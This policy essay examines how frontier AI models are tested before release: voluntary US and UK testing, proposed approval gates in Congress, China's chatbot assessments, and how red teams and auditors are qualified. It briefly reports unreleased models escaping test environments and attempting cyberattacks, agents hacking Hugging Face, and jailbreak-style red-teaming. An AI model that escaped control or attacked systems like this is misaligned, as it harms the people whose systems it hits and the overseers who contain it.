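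AISI, too, is part of a government. When The New York Times visited, AISI's chief technology officer was also an adviser to the prime minister, and its interim director had come from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. AISI publishes many findings, including results that embarrass leading companies and an account of the July incident in its own tests. But ministers could in principle restrict publication, as American officials reportedly did.

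One proposed safeguard is to keep oversight in a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a law on frontier AI, argued that oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). But CAISI was already part of the Commerce Department when its trouble arose, so being in a civilian agency is not enough. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would give staff more protection.

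### Testing that a developer can refuse

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it already happens. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations that no law required, and developers gave it versions of their models with the safeguards removed. AISI broke through the safeguards of every leading model it tested, and companies kept working with it. A company that expects help fixing flaws has a reason to answer testers' questions fully, while one facing a penalty might supply only what is legally required. Agreements are also quicker to change than statutes, which is useful when models improve every few months.

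Refusing would also hurt large American companies. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". OpenAI worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6, and Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The export order against Anthropic would make any company hesitate to refuse the government.

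This pressure gives the government unpredictable influence. Anthropic had had a testing agreement since 2024, but that did not protect it from the order to suspend exports. A developer does not know what it will gain by cooperating, nor does the public know what officials may have asked for in private. The system is strange for a voluntary one, because its rules are secret and a developer that displeases the government may suddenly lose customers.

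The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps in the framework: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The first is the hardest for outsiders to assess because the government has not published a list of participants. A company could refuse to take part, or stop cooperating after one bad result, without its customers finding out. Publishing the names of participating companies would be easy and would reveal no dangerous information.

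A tester that depends on a developer's consent may also be tempted to treat the company leniently to keep its access to the next model. AISI's record suggests that it has resisted this so far, though private reports are harder to judge. The temptation would be greatest when a tester wanted to advise against a launch worth billions of dollars to the developer.

Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord in late September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

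Bills in Congress would make some testing mandatory, which would address refusals but not the shortage of testers. A centre with $10 million a year would struggle to test every frontier model thoroughly, and if the law made companies wait for it, it would face strong pressure to approve models after superficial tests. For companies that already cooperate, more funding and published results would probably improve testing more than a legal duty would. The duty is needed for developers that refuse, and the public may not currently know when one has refused.

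## Making release depend on the tests

Under an approval gate, a developer that refuses testing cannot release its model. Most countries already apply this rule to new aircraft and medicines. The United States has no such rule for AI, although three proposals in Congress would create one in part or in full. China has had an approval gate for public chatbots since 2023.

Making release depend on the tests would turn details that now matter only to careful readers into legal questions. When METR tests an early snapshot of a Claude model today, the worst outcome is a slightly outdated passage in a system card. If the model couldn't be released without passing the test, someone would have to decide whether approval of the snapshot also covered the finished model.

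### From application to decision

The law first has to define which models need approval. President Biden's order used training compute, which is easy to measure before any testing. But developers can improve a model without using more compute, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. A capability threshold, such as the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, tracks danger more closely, but nobody can apply it without first testing the model. A law could combine the two by requiring a quick screening for models above a compute threshold and the full test for those the screening flags.

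The developer then freezes the version it wants to release. It can give the authority a cryptographic hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of them. The authority can later use the code to confirm that the released model is the one the team tested. The frozen version should include the classifiers and standing instructions around the model, because changing these can weaken the safeguards even if the model itself stays the same. Teams can start testing earlier, on snapshots, but the last round has to use the frozen version.

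Next the authority appoints an outside team, or approves one the developer has chosen. A biology team can't judge a cyberattack, so one model may need several teams. Each team should report every successful attack in enough detail for the authority to repeat it, along with the hours it worked, the access it had and the kinds of attack it did not try.

The developer can reply to a finding. It may argue that an alarming answer is scientifically wrong or already in textbooks. It will sometimes be right, so the authority needs its own specialists to settle the dispute. If the developer accepts the finding, it fixes the model and submits a new frozen version.

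The authority should keep a record of every attempt. Suppose a model that should fail has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. A developer that submitted it five times with only trivial changes would have a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8^5). Each retest should include new attacks as well as replays of the old ones.

The authority can then approve the model, refuse it or approve it with conditions. One condition might be that only vetted organisations can use the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

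A developer whose model fails the tests needs a way to appeal, because a wrong decision could cost it billions of dollars. Judges can check whether the authority followed its rules and gave reasons, but few could tell whether a virologist's assessment of the model was right. A technical panel might have to hear disputes about those assessments, partly in private. The appeal also has to be quick, because the model would normally stay unreleased in the meantime.

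Finally, the law has to define what reopens an approval. Retraining, weaker safeguards and new tools, such as access to a web browser, are obvious candidates. Discoveries by outsiders should count too, such as a support program that makes an unchanged model much better at attacking networks. Developers make small updates all the time, and an authority that required a full test for each would soon have no capacity for other work.

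### The team's finding and the authority's judgement

A red team might find that six hours of skilled effort can get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. Whether that risk is acceptable also depends on how many people would make that effort, what other barriers they would face, how much harm one success could do, and how useful the model is to everybody else. Virologists can help assess some of these factors, but they have no special claim to weigh a small chance of an epidemic against the benefits of a better model. An authority that answers to an elected government has a better claim to make that judgement.

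Separating the team's finding from the release decision also protects the finding. If a team's report automatically blocked a launch, the developer would have a strong reason to press the team to call the gap minor. If officials could edit the report, they could present an unpopular decision as a scientific result. A scheme could require the team to sign its findings first. The authority would then have to publish the reasons for its decision, leaving out hazardous details.

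The authority also needs to set a pass standard before it sees any results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 66% refusal rate in SecureBio's test, so it would have passed if the minimum were 60% and failed if it were 90%. An authority that set the minimum after seeing the score could have chosen either result, which would have invited suspicion of favouritism.

A refusal rate on fixed prompts would be a weak standard, because real attackers adapt. A better standard might require that two qualified teams, each with 200 hours and full access, fail to find any reliable way of getting the model to help with a weapon. The choice of 200 hours would be a judgement, but the developer would know the figure in advance. If the standard is a maximum failure rate, that rate also determines how many trials are needed. By the 3/n rule, a limit of one harmful answer in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials with no harmful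 answers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases everything else on such standards, because examiners cannot enforce requirements that nobody has set. It proposes official hazard levels for AI, modelled on the US Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards. NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish the levels within six months, which is a short time for so many agencies to agree on how much help with a weapon is too much.

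A standard fixed in advance can still change between applications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a state bill under which a commission would write standards for AI auditors and review them at least once a year. The July version has a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceed it. Making release depend on tests would require something like the minimum standard, but written for severe risks, because a model can comply with existing law and still be dangerous.

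### Three proposals in Congress

American senators have previously proposed making the release of AI systems depend on safety requirements. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to keep advanced AI systems out of interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a programme under the Energy Department that would have included red-teaming and third-party evaluations. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) also gives the programme a research purpose, to provide Congress with empirical data for later oversight.

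Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since produced a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which first appeared in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

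| Proposal | What release depends on | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meeting government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |

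Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. They think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Formally, it would be a large change, because the voluntary framework that followed Trump's June order cannot require a licence. But the export order against Anthropic has already shown that officials can stop a model by other means.

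A licence and a blocking power differ most when the authority does nothing, because an unlicensed model stays off the market while an unblocked one goes on sale. An understaffed authority would therefore cause delays under the MONITOR Act and let models through under the FRONTIER Act, unless the law set a deadline that changed the outcome.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*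 (2026) also lists civil penalties and a targeted emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the act the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the details may change.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so several generations of models could appear before regular testing began. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no regular programme of tests to inform that decision.

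The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to officials' discretion. The government could act on an outside evaluator's report of a grave danger, but without a binding standard a developer could not easily predict what would lead to a block, so it matters a good deal who decides. In the July version, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the responsible under secretary without Senate confirmation, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), a LessWrong post. The Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The post attributes the difference to a drafting quirk, since an earlier draft had given most of the job to CAISI's director.

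The July version would also have helped reveal dangers after release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the four kinds of incident in the bill's definition did not require actual harm. Under an approval gate, such reports could also prompt the authority to reconsider a model, provided the definition is clear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

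### China's assessment of public chatbots

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The developer does the first round of testing itself or hires a third party. The developer then submits the results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then run their own tests before the service can register.

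A technical standard issued in February 2024 sets unusually concrete requirements for passing. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It draws a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit is a good idea because without it a developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

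Registering many services has not made the process predictable. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had visited one company's office to test its model. An employee of an AI company said that the first attempt had failed for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. Still, 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025, according to the regulator, so a state can make release depend on tests on a large scale without shutting down its AI industry.

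China's experience shows less about whether making release depend on tests can stop catastrophic misuse. The first group of risks in the standard concerns violations of "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The standard tolerates 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may suit a regulator worried about offensive remarks but would be useless for preventing a model from giving instructions on making a pathogen. Officials mainly check what a chatbot tells the public, which takes different skills from measuring what a determined expert could get out of it.

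### Amodei's argument from aircraft and medicines

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for US regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if it judged from the tests that the risks were unacceptable.

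Amodei's argument starts from the premise that AI can now cause harm on a national scale. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. He thought biological risks might soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind, so in June the premise was better supported for cyberattacks than for the other two risks. Developers have since disclosed escapes from test environments, which strengthen the evidence that AI can cause such harm through loss of control.

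Amodei also has to assume that people understand the dangers well enough to regulate them. In 2023 and 2024 he thought they did not, and Anthropic mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose their tests. He feared that a law written too early would impose pointless work and miss the real risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary policy. He writes that with a rigid list, minor requirements can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are missing. His list of four areas could have the same problem. For example, it omits harmful manipulation, which Google tests its models for.

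The third premise is the comparison with aircraft and medicines. Amodei argues that AI models, like these products, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and that governments test such products before the public uses them. This is a good reason to require tests, but tests of AI models differ from those of aircraft and medicines. Aircraft engineers know the physics of flight and have decades of accident records, and hazards such as weather don't adapt to exploit an aircraft's weaknesses. A drug trial can estimate how often future patients will have a side effect, whereas an attacker who finds one working jailbreak can use it every time. So an approved model would deserve less confidence than an approved aircraft, even if its testers were just as careful.

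Finally, Amodei assumes that a government can have the power to block models without abusing it. He would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These protections are plainly needed after the turnover of directors at CAISI and the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. A published standard and a signed report from an outside team would make favouritism harder to hide, but they could not force an official to block a favoured company's model.

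The same essay also supplies a counterexample from medicine. Amodei writes that a typical drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and that a flood of AI-designed drugs could overwhelm the system. He wants faster approval for medicines and new approvals for AI models. These positions are compatible if AI models are getting more dangerous while AI-designed drugs are getting safer, as he expects. But a critic could fairly ask why a new AI regulator would avoid the delays he dislikes in drug regulation.

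Anthropic's own draft bill would restrict releases less than the essay suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

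The word "imminent" could be the draft's main weakness. A red team can show that a model gives working instructions for a weapon, but it can seldom show that somebody is about to use them. The government could therefore have no power to act even after a team finds a very serious gap. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that its design is safe before anyone may fly in it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represents the proposals the company has promoted since June. But the essay's proposal would let the government block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which is much easier to show than imminence.

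### Delay and the shortage of testers

Making release depend on tests delays good models as well as dangerous ones. Some of the harm falls on defenders, such as a bank that could have used a better model to repair its software. The wait is also long compared with the time between models. METR tested Anthropic's two September models only three weeks apart, so six-week reviews would have overlapped, and the first model would have had a successor almost as soon as it went on sale.

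Developers can reduce the delay by letting the teams in during training and leaving only the last round of tests for the frozen version. A deadline for the authority would also help, but the authority might miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model under this framework, and the developer could launch anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The safeguard would then depend on CAISI having enough staff, and a developer might gain by answering questions slowly. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, a staff shortage would block releases. A law could take a middle course, such as allowing a limited release to vetted users when a test is late.

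The shortage of testers is harder to solve. Suppose an authority has four teams, and each test takes a team five weeks on average, including retests. The teams could complete about 41 tests a year if they worked every week. If every model needed both a biology test and a cyber test, they could cover about 20 models. By comparison, CAISI took about two years to complete about 40 evaluations.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would add capacity by bringing in private testers, without waiting for the government to recruit. But private testers would come from the same small group of experts that the government would recruit from. Demand for these experts is rising regardless, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. The SAFE AI Act would need many government staff with rare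 skills, so there is a practical reason for its 18-month delay. An authority could save its experts for models that do worryingly well in a quick screening, although a weak screening could let a dangerous model through.

### Large firms, open models and models kept in-house

Large companies can bear the cost of mandatory approval more easily than small ones. If approval costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. A large company can also employ people who know how the regulator works. A compute threshold exempts most small companies because they cannot afford the largest training runs. The state could also pay for a newcomer's first test. Neither measure helps a start-up that has just raised enough money to compete at the frontier but has no revenue yet.

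*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Newcomers could still launch without a certificate, but so could reckless companies, and the legal protection would weaken certified developers' incentive to fix problems the testers missed. The SAFE AI Act instead combines tests with liability. Any law that makes release depend on tests has to specify whether approval limits liability, because a company with an approved model will probably cite the approval in court.

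A US authority could stop an American company from publishing an open model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one abroad. It might forbid American firms to host or sell the Chinese model, as the 2025 bill's ban on interstate and foreign commerce could have done, but criminals would ignore the ban. The case for a national testing requirement is therefore weaker when an equally capable foreign model is already available. It is stronger when the domestic model is more capable than the foreign ones, because the authority cannot recall an open model after publication.

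The test for an open model also has to be stricter. Users can remove its safeguards and train it further, so trying only jailbreaks would not show everything attackers could do with it. The model has to pass without safeguards and after cheap retraining. Some models that would pass as a closed service would fail as a download. This difference in treatment would be justified because developers can correct a closed service after release but cannot correct copies that users have already downloaded. The developers of models that failed would probably still complain that the gate discriminated against openness.

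Requiring tests before release does not cover models that a company uses only internally. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes unreleased models that broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company could also use an unreleased model to build a more powerful one without asking anyone's permission. China's measures have the same gap, because they exempt organisations that do not offer their AI to the public.

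The SAFE AI Act would address this by also requiring tests before internal deployment. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. Deciding when internal deployment begins is difficult. Staff run a model throughout its training, and testers have to run it too, so the law cannot forbid all use before approval. It could allow work inside a sealed environment and require approval before the model gets internet access, controls company systems or helps train its successor. The testers would then have to check the sealed environment before testing the model.

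## Deciding which outside teams are qualified

A law that makes a model's release depend on outside tests must specify who may run them. If it requires only "a qualified third party", a developer could hire a consultancy that knows nothing about viruses, or a virologist who has never got past a chatbot's safeguards. Either might test the model honestly but miss dangers because they lack the necessary expertise.

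### What makes a team expert enough

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed six conditions for effective outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, effort in proportion to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. An authority can check only some of these when a team applies for recognition. The developer controls access, and the right amount of effort depends on the model, so the authority can't judge either at that stage. A team can document its independence, resources and expertise, but a searching attitude is hard to verify because any applicant can claim to have one.

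Expert red-teaming requires two skills that few people have together. A tester needs to know the threat well enough to recognise a dangerous answer, and to know models well enough to make them produce it. AISI's experts, for example, needed an automated attack to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, and a virologist working alone might not have known how to build that attack.

A team also needs secure premises, because it may receive a model with no safeguards and its notes may contain working attacks that a criminal could copy. Skilled attackers don't always work securely. Anthropic's outside partner, for example, misconfigured its cyber tests, which let Claude reach real systems.

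Some tests require security clearances, which only a government can grant. Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons require them because the design information is secret by law. The case for requiring clearances is weaker for most biological and cyber tests, where a blanket rule would exclude foreign experts and many academics.

Thorough testing is also expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. A small university group with the right knowledge might still be unable to afford an investigation of that size.

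Each requirement reduces the number of teams that qualify. Suppose 60 teams know enough about a particular threat, half of them are skilled with models, half of those have secure premises, and one in five of those has clearances. Only three teams would qualify. An authority can qualify more teams by letting subject experts such as biologists apply jointly with model specialists, and by requiring clearances only for tests that involve classified information.

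### Opening the work to the public

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue against leaving red-teaming to the developers' own specialists. They cite criticisms that in-house teams may know too much about a system to test it blind, tend to use the developer's categories of harm rather than those its users would choose, and lack diversity. They add that most people who can do expert red-teaming on a large scale work for AI companies. They propose public red-teaming, in which a public body helps run an exercise that recruits widely.

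The paper describes three exercises from late 2024. The first was linked to a NIST pilot and open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. For the second, the organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference. The third was Singapore's challenge on cultural harms, which covered nine countries and languages.

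Ordinary users can find problems that specialists overlook. Someone with a food allergy may notice bad advice from a meal planner before a computer scientist does. But testing whether a model reveals spoilers is very different from testing whether it gives dangerous information about pathogens, and opening a weapons test to everyone would give strangers hazardous answers. Several of the paper's co-authors also work for organisations that ran the exercises, so they are not neutral judges of how well these went.

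The selection method is the most useful part for expert testing, because the conference team qualified through results rather than credentials. An authority could set specialists a similar entrance test, such as giving each team a model with ten planted flaws and requiring it to find at least seven. A team with an 85% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, would pass 95% of the time. A team with a 50% chance per flaw would pass 17% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would pass 1% of the time.

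Examiners can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, and they would need new flaws for each round because candidates tell each other about the old ones. Still, an authority would learn more about a team from such a test than from a list of degrees. None of the laws and proposals below clearly requires this kind of test.

### California's designated verifiers

SB 813, one of two laws on outside assessors that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is the closest thing in American law to a state list of qualified AI testers. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate first passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January. On 30 August the Assembly passed an amended version by 67 to 6, and the Senate accepted the amendments without opposition. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's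 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which says the law takes effect on 1 January.

SB 813 leaves the choice of independent verification organisations (IVOs) to California's Government Operations Agency. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application. The agency writes the detailed criteria, but it has to consider at least four things:

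1. whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify suitable metrics and methods;
2. whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
3. whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
4. whether it is independent of the company it assesses.

An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must not rely on the company for its operations or management.

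These criteria leave out much of what a red team needs, including knowledge of a particular threat, secure premises and clearances. Cybersecurity appears only among the possible reasons for suspending or ending a designation, alongside conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements, failure to follow standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence.

The law also does not require the agency to designate IVOs for particular subjects. A firm that checks hiring software for bias could hold the same designation as one that tests whether AI models give help with pathogens. A developer could therefore hire a firm without the relevant expertise and still truthfully advertise that it used a state-designated verifier. The agency has the power to fix this by writing separate criteria for each kind of danger.

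Designated IVOs must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report covers their standards and methods, and any changes to their governance, funding or application details. IVOs may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they explain why. The report does not have to list the models they tested or what they found, so legislators might not learn from it that an IVO missed a serious flaw.

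The enacted text requires the agency to write the application rules, criteria and removal procedures by 1 January 2028. It sets no date for the first designation, although The Next Web describes the deadline as the date by which the state must certify verifiers.

The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including rivals makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria to suit itself, though they may all prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

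### From legal shield to piece of evidence

In March 2025, McNerney rewrote SB 813 so that the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Later versions of the bill offered developers a progressively weaker legal reward for using these bodies.

Suppose a certified model injures someone, who sues the developer. Under the first version of the bill that dealt with AI, the developer could have escaped liability by proving that it had a certificate (an affirmative defence). Amendments in May 2025 reduced this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

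Lawmakers held the bill in committee that month. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit behind it, planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection. Amendments in January 2026 removed the presumption. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

This change makes a bad designation less harmful. Under the original plan, a lax certifier could in effect have sold immunity from lawsuits, and developers would have had a strong reason to choose a lax one. But the legal protection was also the main reason for a developer to pay for certification. A developer now gains a better reputation and one piece of evidence for court, which may not persuade a company that expects a bad result to seek certification.

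Lawmakers also narrowed what an IVO must be able to judge. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, an IVO would have had to be able to verify that a model's risk was "appropriate" for its purpose and users. The enacted law drops the planned commission and its two levels of standard, and it requires only that an IVO have expertise in assessing risks. That change is sensible, because the authority should decide whether a risk is acceptable.

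### California's register of auditors

The second law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which the law defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. However, neither law requires a developer to hire one of these auditors.

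SecureBio's virologists could attack a model in California without registering, because they would be testing the model, not the developer's compliance. If SecureBio also checked whether the developer had followed its published safety framework, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to do, it would probably be conducting a covered audit and would have to register from 2029.

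SB 813 is less clear about whether a team that does only red-teaming can qualify. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The second provision suggests that a team that does only red-teaming can qualify, and the agency would help applicants by confirming this.

Registering as an auditor under AB 1405 is mostly paperwork. An auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of its procedures and the standards it applies. The state does not test the auditor's skill before registering it. Once registered, the auditor must assign people to an audit who collectively have the knowledge it requires, including any specialist expertise.

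The conflict rules are more detailed than SB 813's. Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law lets them start the day after they finish the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company therefore has a reason to avoid offending it.

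Members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. An auditor can be removed for any violation, after written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards for independence and reports if they follow their profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board knows how to discipline accountants but may struggle to judge the quality of an AI audit.

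The register could be expensive to run. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, gives the agency's estimate of $5–10 million a year. The enacted law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered a cost of $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. An accounting firm could afford that, but a non-profit with a dozen specialists might stop doing compliance audits.

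### California's plans to go further

California is trying to move faster than the statutes require. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to fast-track both laws and asked experts to recommend further changes, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued on 18 September, refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to agents that defeated companies' security protocols.

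Their recommendations, published on 18 November, would replace the voluntary approach with baseline standards set by the state and compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that Newsom planned another order to help agencies implement new AI rules quickly. The recommendations are not law, but if they become law, the agency's list will determine who can do the compulsory testing. A vague criterion that does little harm in a voluntary scheme could then let a weak team test the most dangerous models.

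### Illinois and the federal draft

Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits but creates no system for licensing the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Developers therefore have to decide which auditors are competent. An audit by an unqualified firm could formally comply with the law unless officials or a court objected afterwards.

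The Future of Privacy Forum described the bill as awaiting the governor's signature. It has probably become law since, because *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, counts Illinois among the states with frameworks inspired by California's 2025 law. The report does not mention a signing date.

The Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO to audit them within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. They had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it the next day.

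The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the act and whether its measures against catastrophic risks were adequate. CAISI's director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The IVO might have to issue a supplementary report if a model showed unexpected abilities that cast doubt on the IVO's earlier conclusion.

An IVO could hardly judge whether safeguards are adequate unless someone had attacked them, but that could be the developer's own red team. The draft requires the developer to hand over information reasonably necessary for the audit, and the report has to describe the methods used, so an IVO could rely on the developer's red-team results if it disclosed this in the report. A separate part of the draft would set up voluntary testing of models. The text would need an added provision to make outside red-teaming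 compulsory.

The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois most. SB 813 might survive because it regulates verifiers, not developers, but the draft does not make this clear.

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom welcomed the draft for building on Fathom's IVO model. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so its support is unsurprising. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act also relies on IVOs, which suggests the idea will outlast this draft. Virginia dropped an earlier plan to license IVOs directly and has since passed a law to study an IVO system.

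### Appointed experts and external evaluators in the European Union

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission choose the testers itself. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider has complied, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the act's term for the gravest large-scale dangers. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of its scientific panel. The provider must give access, including to source code if necessary, or risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

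Experts whom the European Commission appoints under Article 92 of the EU AI Act need up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The criteria do not require knowledge of viruses or chemical weapons, so the Commission would have to make sure that somebody on the team had it. The experts could red-team the model, since Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself as well as compliance, but the article does not require them to do so or make release depend on their work.

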